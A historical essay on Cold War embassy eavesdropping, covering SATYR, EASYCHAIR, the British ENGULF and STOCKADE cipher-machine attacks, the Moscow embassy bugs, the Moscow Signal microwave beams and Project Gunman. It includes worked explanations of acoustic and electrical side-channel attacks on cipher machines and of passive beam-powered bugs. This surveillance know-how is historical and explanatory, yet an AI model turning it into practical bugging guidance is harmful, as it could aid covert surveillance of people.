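The best-known account of what happened to the device after 1952 comes from Peter Wright, a British engineer at the Marconi company who later became a senior scientist at MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In his memoir *Spycatcher*, Wright says the Americans could not understand the bug and turned to Britain, and that he worked out how it operated in ten weeks. The CIA's *To Catch a Spy* (2025), a book review by the agency's chief historian, still credits him with explaining a device that had baffled American scientists.

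The FBI's files make this hard to accept as it stands. Its laboratory examined the bug on 16 and 17 September 1952, and a memo of 23 September correctly described it as a cavity with a built-in microphone that worked when someone beamed a radio signal at its antenna. By 1 December the FBI had two working copies. Wright probably did study the device or a copy. He mentions the ruptured membrane, which the FBI report confirms, and FBI letters from that autumn refer to British research. He may not have known about the American work.

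Wright then spent about 18 months developing a British version, SATYR, with transmitting and receiving antennas disguised as umbrellas. At a demonstration in London, he put the bug in a flat around the corner from MI5's headquarters and picked up test speech and the sound of a key turning in the door. Crypto Museum's *SATYR*, citing Wright, reports that British, American, Canadian and Australian services used it.

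The two operations that Wright describes in detail produced no intelligence. In 1957 he helped the Canadian police install two devices in a wall of a building in Montreal that Polish diplomats were about to occupy. The Poles had the wall replaced, and an informant later said the Soviets had warned them. In Australia in 1959, the security service hid a device in a window frame of the Soviet embassy and left it off for months in case the returning Soviets were checking for microwaves. When the Australians turned on the beam, they heard papers rustling and a pen scratching, but nobody ever spoke. Wright suspected a mole, but the Soviets did not necessarily need one, because they had also built a receiver into a briefcase to warn them of strong radio signals between 100 MHz and 12 GHz.

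### EASYCHAIR and the desk in The Hague

The CIA's own programme, EASYCHAIR, got its name from a story that was wrong in almost every detail. In October 1952 an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, wrote to a director of the electronics company Philips that the Americans had found plastic, battery-powered microphones in easy chairs, with a range of 10 km. Philips declined the work, and it went to the Dutch Radar Laboratory, a small firm in Noordwijk whose founder knew the head of the BVD from the wartime resistance. Crypto Museum's *EASYCHAIR* dates the firm's first contact with the CIA to 1954, while The Correspondent dates it to 1952, based on released BVD files. The engineers did not learn where the original bug had been until Lodge displayed it.

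In 1955 the CIA gave them a replica of the Great Seal bug. The replica resonated at 1,002 MHz and had worked poorly, and they could not make a reliable version. They also tried a beam at 10 GHz, but walls absorbed too much of it. At 375 MHz, 40 watts was enough to reach a bug in any room of a three-storey building.

Their solution, the Mark I of late 1955, replaced the cavity with diodes and transistors. The circuit converted part of the incoming beam into direct current, which powered a small microphone amplifier. Changes in the current the amplifier drew altered how strongly the antenna reflected the beam. The device still needed no battery, but the beam had to be strong enough to run the electronics. The Mark III of 1958 put the speech on a subcarrier, an intermediate signal that then modulated the reflection, so that someone scanning the radio bands would not hear voices by accident.

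That model went into the Soviet embassy in The Hague. When the BVD learned that the embassy had ordered furniture, its officers persuaded someone at the manufacturer to let them in on a Sunday in November 1958. They drilled a half-inch hole in a corner of what looked like the ambassador's desk, slid in the bug and made a 1 mm opening for sound. A few days later they had to go back to clear the opening because the painters had blocked it.

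The bug did not respond to the equipment in the attic where the BVD watched the embassy, about 125 metres away. The team put a 40-watt transmitter under the canvas of a lorry, parked it outside the embassy, pretended the lorry had broken down, and heard the ambassador laughing. So the bug worked, and the attic equipment was too weak. The engineers built two antennas, each 2 metres square with a gain of 20 decibels, which barely fitted in the room. In free space, such a pair returns 10,000 times as much signal as two antennas with no directional gain, which under the fourth-power rule makes up for a tenfold increase in distance. The engineers also isolated the receiver better from the transmitter, and eventually they could activate the bug reliably from the attic.

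Crypto Museum's *Operation Easy Chair* describes about six months of first-class intelligence, after which the Soviets built a soundproof room and the bug picked up little except German lessons. This account rests largely on a letter by Gerhard Prins, one of the bug's developers. BVD files confirm that officers planted and tested it, and Thijs Hoekstra, who was in the lorry, confirmed his part when he was 95. But a former BVD officer told The Correspondent that the Dutch devices worked poorly and that the service dropped them in the early 1960s. He joined the service's eavesdropping work only in the 1960s, so he may have known more about later devices that disappointed than about the one in the desk.

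By 1962 the programme had reached the Mark V, which could run up to three bugs at once with a 500-watt transmitter. In 1965 the laboratory produced a reliable cavity like Termen's by driving it with pulses, but the device never got past the prototype stage. The CIA had lost interest in strong beams because a target would eventually notice them and because they had become a diplomatic problem after accusations on both sides, including over the microwaves aimed at the US embassy in Moscow. The laboratory moved on to low-power transmitters with their own electricity supply and a remote off switch. An NSA room bug of about 2007 used illumination again, and Crypto Museum's *LOUDAUTO* describes it as a descendant of EASYCHAIR. A small battery powered its circuits, so the beam could be much weaker.

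## British operations ENGULF and STOCKADE against embassy cipher machines

British intelligence used sound and stray electrical signals to attack cipher machines in foreign embassies in London while the CIA and its Dutch partners were trying to overhear Soviet diplomats. In 1956, in an operation called ENGULF, it recorded the sound of an Egyptian machine. In STOCKADE, from 1960 to 1963, it picked up signals that a French machine leaked onto its cable. MI5 worked on both operations with Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's codebreaking agency.

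Most of the story comes from Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which probably overstates his part in explaining the Great Seal bug. Other evidence supports the physics and some of the circumstances, but much less of his account of the results.

### What Britain knew about its own machines

*Whitehall wiring* (Aldrich, 2012) dates British alarm about leaking cipher machines to the early 1950s. Officials learned that the machines and nearby equipment could radiate plaintext as far as 200 yards (about 180 m), and that copper pipes and central heating could make the leak worse. This cast doubt on many British machines, including the much-admired Rockex II, and helped lead to the creation of the London Communications Security Agency in 1953. The Soviets read encrypted traffic from the British embassy in Moscow by exploiting sound and electrical leakage from the Rockex.

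The new agency's technical staff worked at Eastcote, on the western edge of London, and cooperated closely with the Post Office's research engineers at nearby Dollis Hill. Those engineers had helped build Colossus, the wartime codebreaking computer, and took part in the British-American operation to tap Soviet cables through a tunnel under East Berlin. The Post Office was then a government department and ran the country's telephone and telex lines. It also staffed two secret units that worked on speech encryption and cipher equipment, until it asked in 1963 to be relieved of them. British intelligence could therefore call on Post Office staff who understood the cables and had an ordinary reason to visit an embassy.

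### How a clerk set a Hagelin machine

The Egyptians used a machine designed by Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer who sold small mechanical cipher machines to many governments. The best-documented model is the US Army's M-209. According to Bell Labs, this machine and its close relatives were in use from the 1930s until at least the 1950s. The Egyptian embassy may have had a different model, but the models share a basic design.

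The M-209 has six wheels side by side, with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions. Behind them is a rotating drum of 27 sliding bars. The clerk sets three things:

1. Each position on each wheel has a small pin, 131 in all. The clerk pushes each pin to one side to make it active or to the other to make it inactive.
2. Each bar carries two movable lugs. The clerk slides each lug opposite one of the wheels or into a neutral spot.
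3. The clerk turns each wheel by hand to a starting letter.

To encrypt a letter, the clerk selects it and makes the drum turn once. A bar slides sideways if one of its lugs meets a wheel whose pin is active, and the number of bars that slide determines the encrypted letter. If we number the letters A to Z from 0 to 25, the rule is

c = (25 + k − p) mod 26

where p is the plaintext letter, k the number of bars that slide and c the encrypted letter, and "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. Suppose the plaintext letter is E, which is 4, and ten bars slide. Then c is 31 mod 26, which is 5, or F. The receiving machine applies the same rule to F and gets E back. After each letter all six wheels move on by one position, which brings new pins into play and usually changes k.

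American clerks kept the same pin and lug settings for about a day but chose new starting positions for every message. According to *Book Review*, an online review of Wright's memoir, British listeners heard the Egyptian machine being set up each day.

### What a few wheel positions are worth

A wheel clicks each time it moves one position. A listener who knows that the 26-position wheel last stopped at F and hears nine clicks as the clerk turns it forward can work out that it now stands at O. The listener must also tell the wheels apart, perhaps by the order in which the clerk turns them or by small differences in their sound, and notice if the clerk turns one back. Wright said the recordings revealed the positions of only some of the wheels.

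That could still be enough. The M-209 shows why, though the figures here are an illustration and not the Egyptian machine's actual figures. Suppose that the codebreakers already know the pins and lugs and need only the starting positions. The number of possibilities is

26 × 25 × 23 × 21 × 19 × 17 = 101,405,850

If the microphone reveals the positions of the first three wheels, the codebreakers have to search only the other three:

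21 × 19 × 17 = 6,783

This cuts the search by a factor of 14,950. A device could test a starting position by decrypting the opening of a message and checking whether it makes sense. At one test a second, it would need more than three years to try every combination of positions for all six wheels, but less than two hours for the remaining three.

The method still works if the listener miscounts slightly. If each of the three counts might be off by one click in either direction, each wheel has three possible positions, and the codebreakers have to test 27 × 6,783 = 183,141 combinations. At one per second, that takes about two days.

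But it is a large assumption that the codebreakers know the pin and lug settings. The pins alone can be arranged in 2¹³¹ ways, and the wheel positions are of little use without the arrangement. Codebreakers would have to work it out by other means, for example from two messages that a careless clerk had encrypted with the same settings. They could then use it until the clerk changed the pins, with the microphone supplying the wheel positions. In principle, a recording could reveal much more, because the number of bars that slide for each letter is k. Anyone who could count them by ear could use the formula to recover each letter of an intercepted message, though there is no sign that ENGULF achieved this.

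### The telephone in the Egyptian embassy

In Wright's account, MI5 reached the machine through a telephone that stood close enough to pick up its sounds. Hanging up a telephone normally opens a switch that disconnects the microphone. If an engineer bypasses that switch, the microphone stays live and the telephone line carries the sounds of the room out of the building, so the eavesdropper needs no transmitter or new cable. In early 1956, Americans sweeping for bugs also found telephones altered in this way at the headquarters of US European Command.

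Telephone lines in the 1950s carried only a limited range of frequencies, but that could be enough to distinguish clicks. In Boak's telephone recording of the KL-15 keyboard, listeners could still tell one key from another.

MI5 therefore needed access to one telephone. The Post Office could provide it without the cooperation of embassy staff, because it owned the telephone and the line and its engineers could visit to repair a fault. GCHQ also needed copies of the encrypted telegrams, but it could get those outside the embassy, from radio or commercial telegraph traffic.

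In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal. Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel to attack Egypt, and their troops landed in early November. Wright says that GCHQ read the London embassy's cipher throughout the crisis. He says one telegram, about a meeting in Moscow between the Soviet foreign minister and the Egyptian ambassador, described Soviet preparations to mobilize aircraft against Britain. By his account, the alarm it caused did as much as anything to make Prime Minister Anthony Eden withdraw.

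The first part of this is plausible. On 6 November, the day Britain agreed to a ceasefire, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told President Eisenhower that the Soviets had promised the Egyptians they would do something about the fighting. The White House record does not give the source, which could have been an Egyptian telegram or something else. The claim about Eden is much weaker, because the cabinet could see it was in trouble without an intercepted telegram. The Soviet premier had openly threatened Britain in a letter on 5 November, and the United States was putting heavy pressure on the pound.

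Wright also says that Soviet technicians swept the embassy for the Egyptians and left the listening device in place. He suspected that they wanted Britain to read the telegrams and take the Soviet threat seriously. If he was right, the telegrams were genuine but the Soviets had shaped their contents for GCHQ to read, so decrypting them could not have revealed that the threat was a bluff.

The operation was also of limited value during the war because Egypt broke off diplomatic relations with Britain at the start of November. According to a Foreign Office minute, the ambassador and his staff were in London until at least 8 November, but after they left there was no clerk for the microphone to pick up. Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright* gives only the year 1956 for ENGULF.

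### Plaintext on the French cable

Some years before the British attacked the French embassy's cipher machine, they had planned with the Americans to strengthen French diplomatic ciphers. NSA's *Plan for Improving the Cryptographic Security of French Diplomatic Communications*, apparently from the early 1950s, listed London, Paris and Washington among the posts that handled the most critical information. It recommended that these posts use the Combined Cipher Machine, a rotor machine that Britain and the United States shared, with a new rotor arrangement for each message. A related NSA paper called the matter urgent and proposed a long-term loan of British and American equipment, starting with about 20 of these machines.

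STOCKADE exploited an electrical leak that a better cipher would not have stopped. A cipher machine's plaintext and cipher circuits usually share a power supply and an electrical ground, and their wires may run close together. A change in current on the plaintext side can therefore slightly change the voltage on the line that leaves the building. The CIA had found the same kind of leak in an American mixer in 1951.

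According to Wright, his team tapped the embassy's cable and noticed a faint second signal alongside the encrypted traffic. It turned out to be the plaintext. We can write the voltage on such a line as

v(t) = c(t) + a·p(t) + n(t)

where c(t) is the encrypted signal, p(t) the plaintext signal, a the small fraction of it that leaks across and n(t) the noise. The encrypted signal is strong, so a receiver can read its on-off elements almost without error. An engineer can then build a clean copy of c(t) and subtract it, which leaves only the plaintext trace and the noise.

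Some invented but reasonable numbers show that this can work. Telex lines usually carried 50 elements a second, so each lasted 20 milliseconds. Suppose the line signal is 80 volts, a thousandth of the plaintext signal leaks through, and the noise is 200 millivolts in a band 5 kHz wide. The trace is then 80 millivolts, and a single reading would be too noisy to use. But a receiver can average about 200 independent readings during each element. That reduces the noise by the square root of 200, or about 14 times, to 14 millivolts, which is well below the trace. An eavesdropper can do this even though the message passes through the machine only once, because each element lasts so long.

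The subtraction is the harder part. A 1 percent error in the copy of the encrypted signal leaves 800 millivolts, ten times the size of the trace, so the engineer has to reproduce how the cable rounds and delays each pulse. A filter can help if the leak consists of sharp spikes from relays, because these contain high frequencies that the slower telegraph pulses mostly lack. The memoir gives too little detail to show what mix of methods Wright's team used.

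High frequencies fade quickly along a telephone cable, and exchange equipment may rebuild the pulses, which would remove the trace altogether. The team therefore had to tap the cable near the embassy, before it reached such equipment, and needed premises nearby for its receivers. Only the Post Office could readily provide access to the cable, because it knew which pair of wires served the embassy and could work on them without arousing suspicion. It is less clear who arranged the premises. Unlike the ENGULF team, this one did not need to alter anything inside the embassy.

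### What London read and how little it changed

Crypto Museum says that MI5 and GCHQ could read cipher traffic both to and from the embassy from 1960 to 1963. A leak onto the outgoing line most obviously exposes outgoing messages, but plaintext could also leak when the machine decrypts an incoming message. Someone who has both the plaintext and the encrypted version of an outgoing message can also work out the key, which could help codebreakers read the replies if the embassy and Paris used the same machine settings in both directions. Recovering the key would not help against a one-time tape, which uses each piece of key only once.

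Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's government applied to join the European Economic Community in August 1961, and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, publicly rejected the application in January 1963. Wright says that GCHQ followed every French move in the negotiations and that the foreign secretary regularly received verbatim copies of de Gaulle's telegrams. He adds that Britain gave the Americans details about French plans for a nuclear force.

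Wright conceded that de Gaulle was determined to keep Britain out of the Community and that no amount of intelligence could have changed that. The telegrams might have shown British ministers what French diplomats in London were reporting and what Paris told them to say. They were less likely to contain de Gaulle's private reasoning, which he had no need to send to his embassy.

It is also unclear how the access ended. Crypto Museum gives 1963 as the last year but no cause. The French may have replaced the machine or put a filter on the line. Either change could have removed the trace even if they did not know anyone was reading it. De Gaulle's veto ended the negotiations that had made the traffic valuable, but it gave Britain no reason to stop listening.

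### The evidence apart from Wright

Many later descriptions of the two operations repeat Wright. Crypto Museum lists his memoir among its references. *Breaking the Code*, Anderson's review of a book about the *Spycatcher* affair, treats ENGULF and STOCKADE as real technical successes, but it does so while summarizing Wright's career. A newspaper review in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, also links the bugging of the French embassy to the first Common Market application, but its source is the memoir. Academic historians of British signals intelligence have cited the memoir for both operations, so their agreement with Wright adds little independent evidence.

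The British government did not confirm the book's details when it tried to stop publication. The National Archives' *The Spycatcher affair* explains that the government's case rested on Wright's duty of confidentiality, whether or not his allegations were true. In Australia, Anderson recounts, the government even invited the court to assume that everything in the book was true, but this was a legal tactic.

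An operation that does not appear in the authorised history of GCHQ could still have taken place. John Ferris wrote the book with official help, but GCHQ opened only parts of its archive to him, according to New Books Network's *John Ferris, "Behind the Enigma"*.

The account of ENGULF has some independent support. On 20 September 1956 the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, wrote to GCHQ's director to praise the volume and value of its material on the Middle East. The letter shows that GCHQ was producing useful intelligence during the crisis, but not that any of it came from a microphone. GCHQ might have broken Egyptian messages by ordinary codebreaking. German codebreakers had sometimes read M-209 traffic during the Second World War by exploiting operators' mistakes. Around 1977, James Reeds, Dennis Ritchie and Robert Morris found a way to solve long M-209 messages by computer from the encrypted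 text alone.

Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who turned against the agency, provides stronger support for the method. His memoir, *Inside the Company*, was published in 1975, twelve years before Wright's, and describes a CIA operation against the Egyptian embassy in Montevideo, Uruguay, in the mid-1960s. Technicians used contact microphones, which pick up vibrations through a solid surface, to record the embassy's Hagelin machine as the clerk set it. NSA analysts worked out the settings from the recordings and used them to decrypt intercepted telegrams. Agee and Wright, who had worked for different countries' intelligence services, thus described nearly the same attack on Egyptian cipher machines. NSA's acoustic tests of about 1955 also support the method. This evidence makes the core of ENGULF credible, but it doesn't confirm what Wright said about the Moscow telegram or Eden's decision.

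Less evidence supports the account of STOCKADE. The CIA's 1951 test shows that plaintext can escape along a signal line, and the NSA papers show that Britain and the United States had studied the weaknesses of French diplomatic ciphers closely. But Wright is the only source for the tap on the embassy's cable, the recovery of the plaintext and the delivery of de Gaulle's telegrams to the foreign secretary.

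## Hidden antennas and microwave beams around US posts

While MI5 was tapping the French cable in London, American security officers were finding suspicious antennas, wires and radio beams around US posts abroad. NSA suspected that some of these were there to collect emanations from cipher machines, but the Americans never found a copy of what the other side had collected with them.

### An antenna across the street in Japan

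In 1962 an officer in a very small intelligence detachment in Japan was routinely inspecting the ground within 200 feet (60 m) of the cryptocenter. A Japanese government-controlled hospital stood across the street, about 100 feet (30 m) away. Under the eaves of the hospital's carport, he noticed a carefully concealed dipole, a simple antenna with two arms, whose wires ran through the cinderblock wall. The hospital's roof was covered with television antennas, all pointing towards Tokyo except one, which pointed straight at the cryptocenter.

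Boak, who opened his lecture on TEMPEST with this story, said the officer received orders to examine the dipole and perhaps recover it. Counterintelligence officers tried to watch the carport that night, but the antenna was gone by the next day. A dipole works best at a wavelength about twice its length, so its length alone would have given NSA some idea of which frequencies the owner wanted.

At 100 feet, the antenna was only slightly farther from its apparent target than the Bell engineers had been from theirs on Varick Street. Either antenna could have had an innocent explanation. Somebody may have knocked one of the antennas on the roof out of line, and the dipole was horizontal, as television antennas often are. But hiding a television antenna under the eaves and removing it within a day of its discovery is harder to explain. Boak did not say who had put it there. Soviet agents or a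 Japanese service curious about its American ally's messages could have used the hospital.

### The microphones and the grid in Moscow

The Soviets bugged the US embassy in Moscow, which had moved into its building in 1953. A 1964 State Department assessment found that complete Soviet control of the site during construction had made an elaborate listening system possible.

The Americans found it because Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, defected to the United States in February 1964 and named particular offices. *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats*, a chapter of the State Department's security history, describes the search that followed. Technicians took apart the military attaché's office on the tenth floor. They removed the wiring, tore up the parquet and burned out a jackhammer on the plaster, but found nothing in ten days. Then they cut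 the radiator from its pipe and saw a hole in the wall behind it, about 3/16 of an inch (5 mm) wide, that led to a microphone a foot (30 cm) inside the wall.

The State Department's museum page *Bugged Brick from U.S. Embassy Moscow* describes a bug that technicians found in the embassy in the 1960s. It could pick up sound from deep inside the wall because a hollow tube carried the sound through a narrow hole in a brick to the electronics behind.

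The technicians found more microphones behind other radiators. The security history gives the total as 52 in its text and 64 in a picture caption, while NSA and the press of the time reported more than 40. Time reported an estimate that the microphones were twelve years old and still working. If so, they were in place before the Americans moved in, and the Soviets could have listened for about eleven years.

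American sweeps had little chance of finding them earlier. In 1959 the embassy's security officer admitted that the State Department had no equipment that could detect the newer kinds of bug. Until then, technicians had found most bugs by searching rooms by hand, and had used instruments mainly to trace the wires afterwards. Hand searches could also mislead. Using the same methods, technicians found 37 microphones behind radiators in the Warsaw embassy and a second network of 17 behind a baseboard. John Bagnal, who had worked on both searches, later speculated that the baseboard microphones were decoys meant to make searchers stop looking.

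NSA worried that the microphones had picked up cipher machines, but it was more puzzled by other things the technicians found in the walls. They traced three coaxial cables to the attic, where the cables joined a crude metal grill, 4 feet by 16 (1.2 by 4.9 m), buried 6 or 7 inches deep in the concrete floor. The State Department's historians call the grill an antenna and place it above the room next to the communications center, while NSA places it directly above the communications area. NSA also wanted to know the purpose of a wire that ended in a fine mesh of hair-like strands. Boak identified the strands as Litz wire, which engineers use to reduce losses at radio frequencies up to about a megahertz and which a room microphone would not normally need.

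A buried grid would have been well placed to collect emanations. Within about λ/2π of a small electrical source, the electric field falls with roughly the cube of distance. At 1 MHz the wavelength λ is 300 metres, so this region extends about 48 metres. The field at a grid 3 metres from a teletypewriter would then be about 1,000 times as strong as at an antenna 30 metres away, before counting any loss through the walls in between. The coaxial cable would also protect the signal from interference on its way out. However, the grid might instead have served as an antenna for the bugging system, and nobody has published a test of what it could pick up.

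The State Department put special shielding around the embassy's code room in 1962 or 1963. If the Soviets laid the grid during construction, they may have had nearly ten years to use it before the shielding was installed.

Maneki writes that until the 1980s the United States believed the Soviets had used only audio bugs against the embassy. That may have been the general view, but NSA's communications-security staff had clearly suspected more since 1964. The 1964 assessment does not settle the matter, because the government still withholds the nine lines that follow its description of the bugs. The released text concludes that the Soviets would have learned about negotiations with them and about the embassy's daily work, including the military attachés' program.

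NSA connected the grid with the 1954 Soviet interference limits, which were oddly strict on teletypewriters. A government that only wanted to protect radio reception would normally worry more about noisier equipment. The strictness makes sense if Soviet engineers knew that a teletypewriter's faint signal could reveal a message. But the Soviets could also have wanted teletypewriters quiet because they often stand beside sensitive radio receivers. Even on NSA's reading, limits that protected Soviet machines are not evidence of attacks on American ones.

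### The Moscow Signal

In 1964, the technicians traced the listening posts to an apartment building across the street from the embassy. A microwave beam was reaching the embassy from the same direction. Americans called this beam, and those that later replaced it, the Moscow Signal.

The best public account of the measurements is the Senate Commerce Committee's staff report *Microwave Irradiation of the U.S. Embassy in Moscow* (1979). It dates the discovery to about 1953, but the State Department recorded little until the early 1960s, when it got equipment to measure the beam on site. By early 1963, recorders were running continuously. *Release of Moscow Signal Fact Sheet* (Eagleburger, 1976), a State Department cable to Moscow containing a fact sheet for embassy staff, adds details about the later beams. The table gives intensities in microwatts per square centimetre (µW/cm²).

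| Period | Direction | Frequency | Time on air | Highest intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1963 to mid-1975 | West | 2.56–4.1 GHz | About a third of the time | About 5 |
| From May 1975 | East | About 0.6–9.5 GHz | Up to 14 hours a day | 13 |
| From August or October 1975 | South | Similar to the eastern beam | Up to 14 hours a day | 18, with both beams on |
| Spring 1976 to January 1979 | East and south | As before | Usually 8.5 to 20 hours a day | About 2 outside, below 0.2 inside |

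The eastern beam had appeared briefly in 1973 and 1974 before it became permanent. The western beam was a continuous wave, while the later beams carried wideband noise and were sometimes pulsed. The two sources mostly agree, but the Senate staff put the start of the southern beam in August 1975 and Eagleburger put it in October. The fact sheet limits the western beam to about eight hours a day, but the Senate staff recorded sequences of up to about 48 hours, so eight hours can only have been an average.

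It did not take a powerful transmitter to produce the western beam. In 1963 an embassy security officer reported that the beam was 50 feet (15 m) across. A circle of that width has an area of about 182 square metres, and 5 µW/cm² is 0.05 watts per square metre, so the power passing through the circle was at most

P = 0.05 × 182 ≈ 9 watts

A 1969 diagram shows the beam covering the third to the tenth floors, which would make it more than 50 feet (15 metres) high. If it was 15 metres wide and nearly 30 metres high, it carried up to about 17 watts, less than half the power of the transmitter that the CIA's Dutch partners had hidden under the canvas of a lorry in The Hague.

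The State Department's *Further Approach on Moscow Microwave Signal* (1969), a memo with cables attached, records how little the Americans could do about the beam. Ambassador Jacob Beam gave Soviet officials a diagram tracing it to a nearby apartment. They denied that any beam existed, blamed the signal on electronic equipment in nearby institutes and laboratories, and offered to take joint measurements inside the embassy. The Americans did not want Soviet instruments in the building, and they expected the Soviets to turn off the beam during any test. The Americans had already considered and rejected jamming the beam, breaking off talks on new embassy buildings, and aiming a similar beam at the Soviet embassy in Washington.

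When the stronger beams arrived in 1975, President Gerald Ford complained to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Scowcroft (1976), Ford's national security adviser, answered the Soviet reply with a note telling the Soviet ambassador that Brezhnev seemed to have "a different set of facts". The Soviet foreign minister called the beams an "imaginary issue" (National Security Archive, *Declassified Records Detail Diplomatic Efforts to End Microwave Radiation*).

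The State Department did not tell embassy employees about the beams until early 1976, although the press had reported them in 1972. It had believed that the radiation was harmless and that knowing about it would only worry the staff more. The Senate staff called this indefensible. According to Schumaker, a diplomat who later served in Moscow, Ambassador Walter Stoessel reportedly threatened to resign unless his staff were told.

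In February 1976 the embassy fitted aluminium screens to all its windows, which cut the intensity inside by about 90 percent. The Moscow Signal continued almost daily until January 1979, when it stopped, reportedly because of a fire in one or more of the buildings that housed the transmitters. Schumaker writes that beams reportedly struck the embassy until at least 1988. The Senate staff finished their report in April 1979, so they could not have known whether the Soviets later started again.

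### What the beams could have been for

The CIA wrote in *Moscow Signal Activity* (1976) that the purpose of the beams "has never been understood". It sent this short paper to the State Department's congressional office that February, so the paper may omit more sensitive suspicions. The measurements rule out very few explanations, but they fit some better than others.

The Soviets had already used a beam to read the microphone in the Great Seal, and the Moscow Signal was strong enough to read bugs in the same way. At 3 GHz, a half-wave dipole collects the energy falling on about 13 square centimetres, so it would receive about 65 microwatts from a 5 µW/cm² beam. That was little power for a 1960s transistor amplifier, but a retro-reflector does not need a power supply.

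Suppose that an implant sent all 65 microwatts back equally in every direction. A receiving antenna with an area of one square metre, 100 metres away, would collect about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. The thermal noise it would have to compete with is

N = kTB

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and B the bandwidth. For a 5 kHz voice channel at room temperature, N is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ watts. Even if walls cut the signal to a thousandth over the round trip, and only 1 percent of what remained carried speech, the voice would still be more than 200 times as strong as the noise. The harder problem would be separating it from the much larger reflection off the building.

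The hours also fit, because the later beams were on very little at weekends, when fewer people would have been working in the offices. But the microphones the technicians traced in 1964 ran on wires and needed no beam. No official account of that search describes a reflecting implant, though NSA mentioned "unpublicized gadgets" among the finds. The beam also continued for years after the Americans had torn out the microphones, so if it was being used to read bugs, they must have been ones the Americans had missed.

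Charles Gandy, an NSA engineer who surveyed the embassy in 1978, thought the beams activated bugs much more advanced than the one in the Great Seal, according to Schumaker's summary of Eric Haseltine's 2019 book about Gandy. Schumaker adds that this view is still highly controversial. American technicians recovered a hidden antenna system from an embassy chimney in 1978, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2024).

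The window screens give a rough test of this theory. A reflected signal has to pass through a screen twice, so a screen that blocks 90 percent of the power each way leaves only 1 percent of the echo. The Soviets also reduced the beams from about 13 to 2 µW/cm². Together, these changes would have made the echo from an implant behind a screened window about 650 times weaker. Eavesdroppers who depended on that echo would probably have turned the transmitter up. However, Soviet leaders may have overruled them for diplomatic reasons, or the remaining signal may have been strong enough.

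Gandy also believed that the beams could pick up signals from ordinary electronic equipment in unprotected areas, as well as voices from windows. The target is consistent with this, since the beams fell on the upper floors and the communications center was next to a room just below the attic.

But the code room had been shielded since 1962 or 1963, and the Soviets kept the beam on the building for another 15 years or more. They would have had to target typewriters and other machines outside the shield, or find a gap in it. Because of NSA's redactions, it is unclear whether flooding worked at this range with the receivers of the time.

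The Soviets said the beams were meant to jam American electronic equipment. Schumaker considers this explanation suspect because it came from the Soviets. It also contradicts their earlier denial that any beam existed.

Jamming does fit the later beams well, since wideband noise is a standard way to jam a receiver when its frequency is unknown. Suppose the embassy was trying to pick up a one-watt Soviet transmitter a kilometre away that radiated equally in all directions. The signal would reach the embassy at about 0.000008 µW/cm². If the Soviets spread a 13 µW/cm² noise beam evenly from 0.6 to 9.5 GHz, a 10 MHz channel would contain about 0.015 µW/cm² of noise, some 1,800 times as much as the signal.

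American press reports in 1976 linked the weaker beams to the removal of electronic equipment from the embassy. Eagleburger's cable to the ambassador that July is consistent with such a bargain. He wrote that the Soviets would go no further unless the United States was willing to "do some things ourselves", but he did not name those things.

Jamming explains the western beam less well. It covered a much narrower band and was off about two-thirds of the time, which would have left the embassy free to listen. The Soviets may therefore have used the western beam and the noise beams for different purposes, and chosen the apartment across the street for the first transmitter because it was convenient.

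Some Americans feared that the Soviets meant the beams to harm the staff or influence their behavior. The beams were far weaker than the 10,000 µW/cm² that American standards allowed for workers. The fact sheet shows that they exceeded the Soviet limit for the general population, although the Senate committee's chairman wrote that they stayed within it. That limit was 1 µW/cm², compared with 10 µW/cm² for a working day. Even the western beam reached five times the public limit, and some families lived in the building.

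Still, a government that wanted to hurt people could easily have used more power and would have had no reason to stop at weekends, when residents were at home. From 1965 to 1970 a Pentagon project called Pandora exposed monkeys to an imitation of the signal at about 4,000 to 5,000 µW/cm². The first investigator reported that two monkeys performed learned tasks worse after 11 to 21 days, but later experiments did not confirm this. A scientific committee concluded that the project had not answered the question because its controls were poor and its equipment kept failing.

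The largest health study came from Johns Hopkins University, which compared people who served in Moscow between 1953 and 1976 with staff at eight other US posts in Eastern Europe. The researchers traced 1,719 Moscow employees and 2,460 from the other posts. After adjusting for age, they found that deaths in the Moscow group were 47 percent of the number expected from death rates in the general population, against 59 percent in the comparison group. Moscow employees reported more depression, irritability, memory loss and difficulty concentrating, but these symptoms were most common among those with the least exposure. The team found no convincing evidence that microwaves had harmed anyone. The study was weaker on the later beams, because it ended too soon to detect slow-growing cancers in people who arrived in 1975, and its records of who had worked where were unreliable. The researchers recommended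 further monitoring, but Schumaker found no sign that anyone had done this systematically. He developed leukemia after serving in Moscow and suspects the beams, though he says he does not know the cause. He also asks whether they are linked to the illnesses that American officials began reporting from Havana in 2016, but offers no direct evidence.

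## Project Gunman and the Soviet typewriter implants

In July 1984 an NSA technician X-rayed an electric typewriter from the US embassy in Moscow and found a device that recorded keystrokes and sent them out by radio. Searchers had found a grid and wires in the embassy in 1964, but NSA could only guess at their purpose. This time it had a whole device to take apart. Searchers eventually found sixteen of these implants, thirteen in Moscow and three in the US consulate in Leningrad (now St Petersburg).

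Soviet technicians had fitted magnets to the typewriters' moving parts and had hidden sensors and a transmitter next to them. The implants detected the parts' movement and produced their own signal, so they did not exploit compromising emanations.

### The French warning

In January 1983 the French embassy in Moscow told Paris that it had found bugs in all its teleprinters. *Soviets Spied On Embassy, French Say* (Dobbs, 1985) reported this from an embassy message that the magazine *Le Point* had obtained. The embassy had installed the machines between October 1976 and February 1977, so the Soviets could have read its traffic for about six years. The French foreign ministry refused to comment.

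NSA learned in August 1983 that an ally had found a bug, and sent specialists to examine it. Maneki does not name the ally, but she writes that the bug was in equipment other than typewriters, which fits the French teleprinters. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug* names France. The bug was wireless and remotely controlled, and someone without technical training could install it quickly. The specialists thought that whoever had built the industry to make it must have made more, and that the United States was an obvious target.

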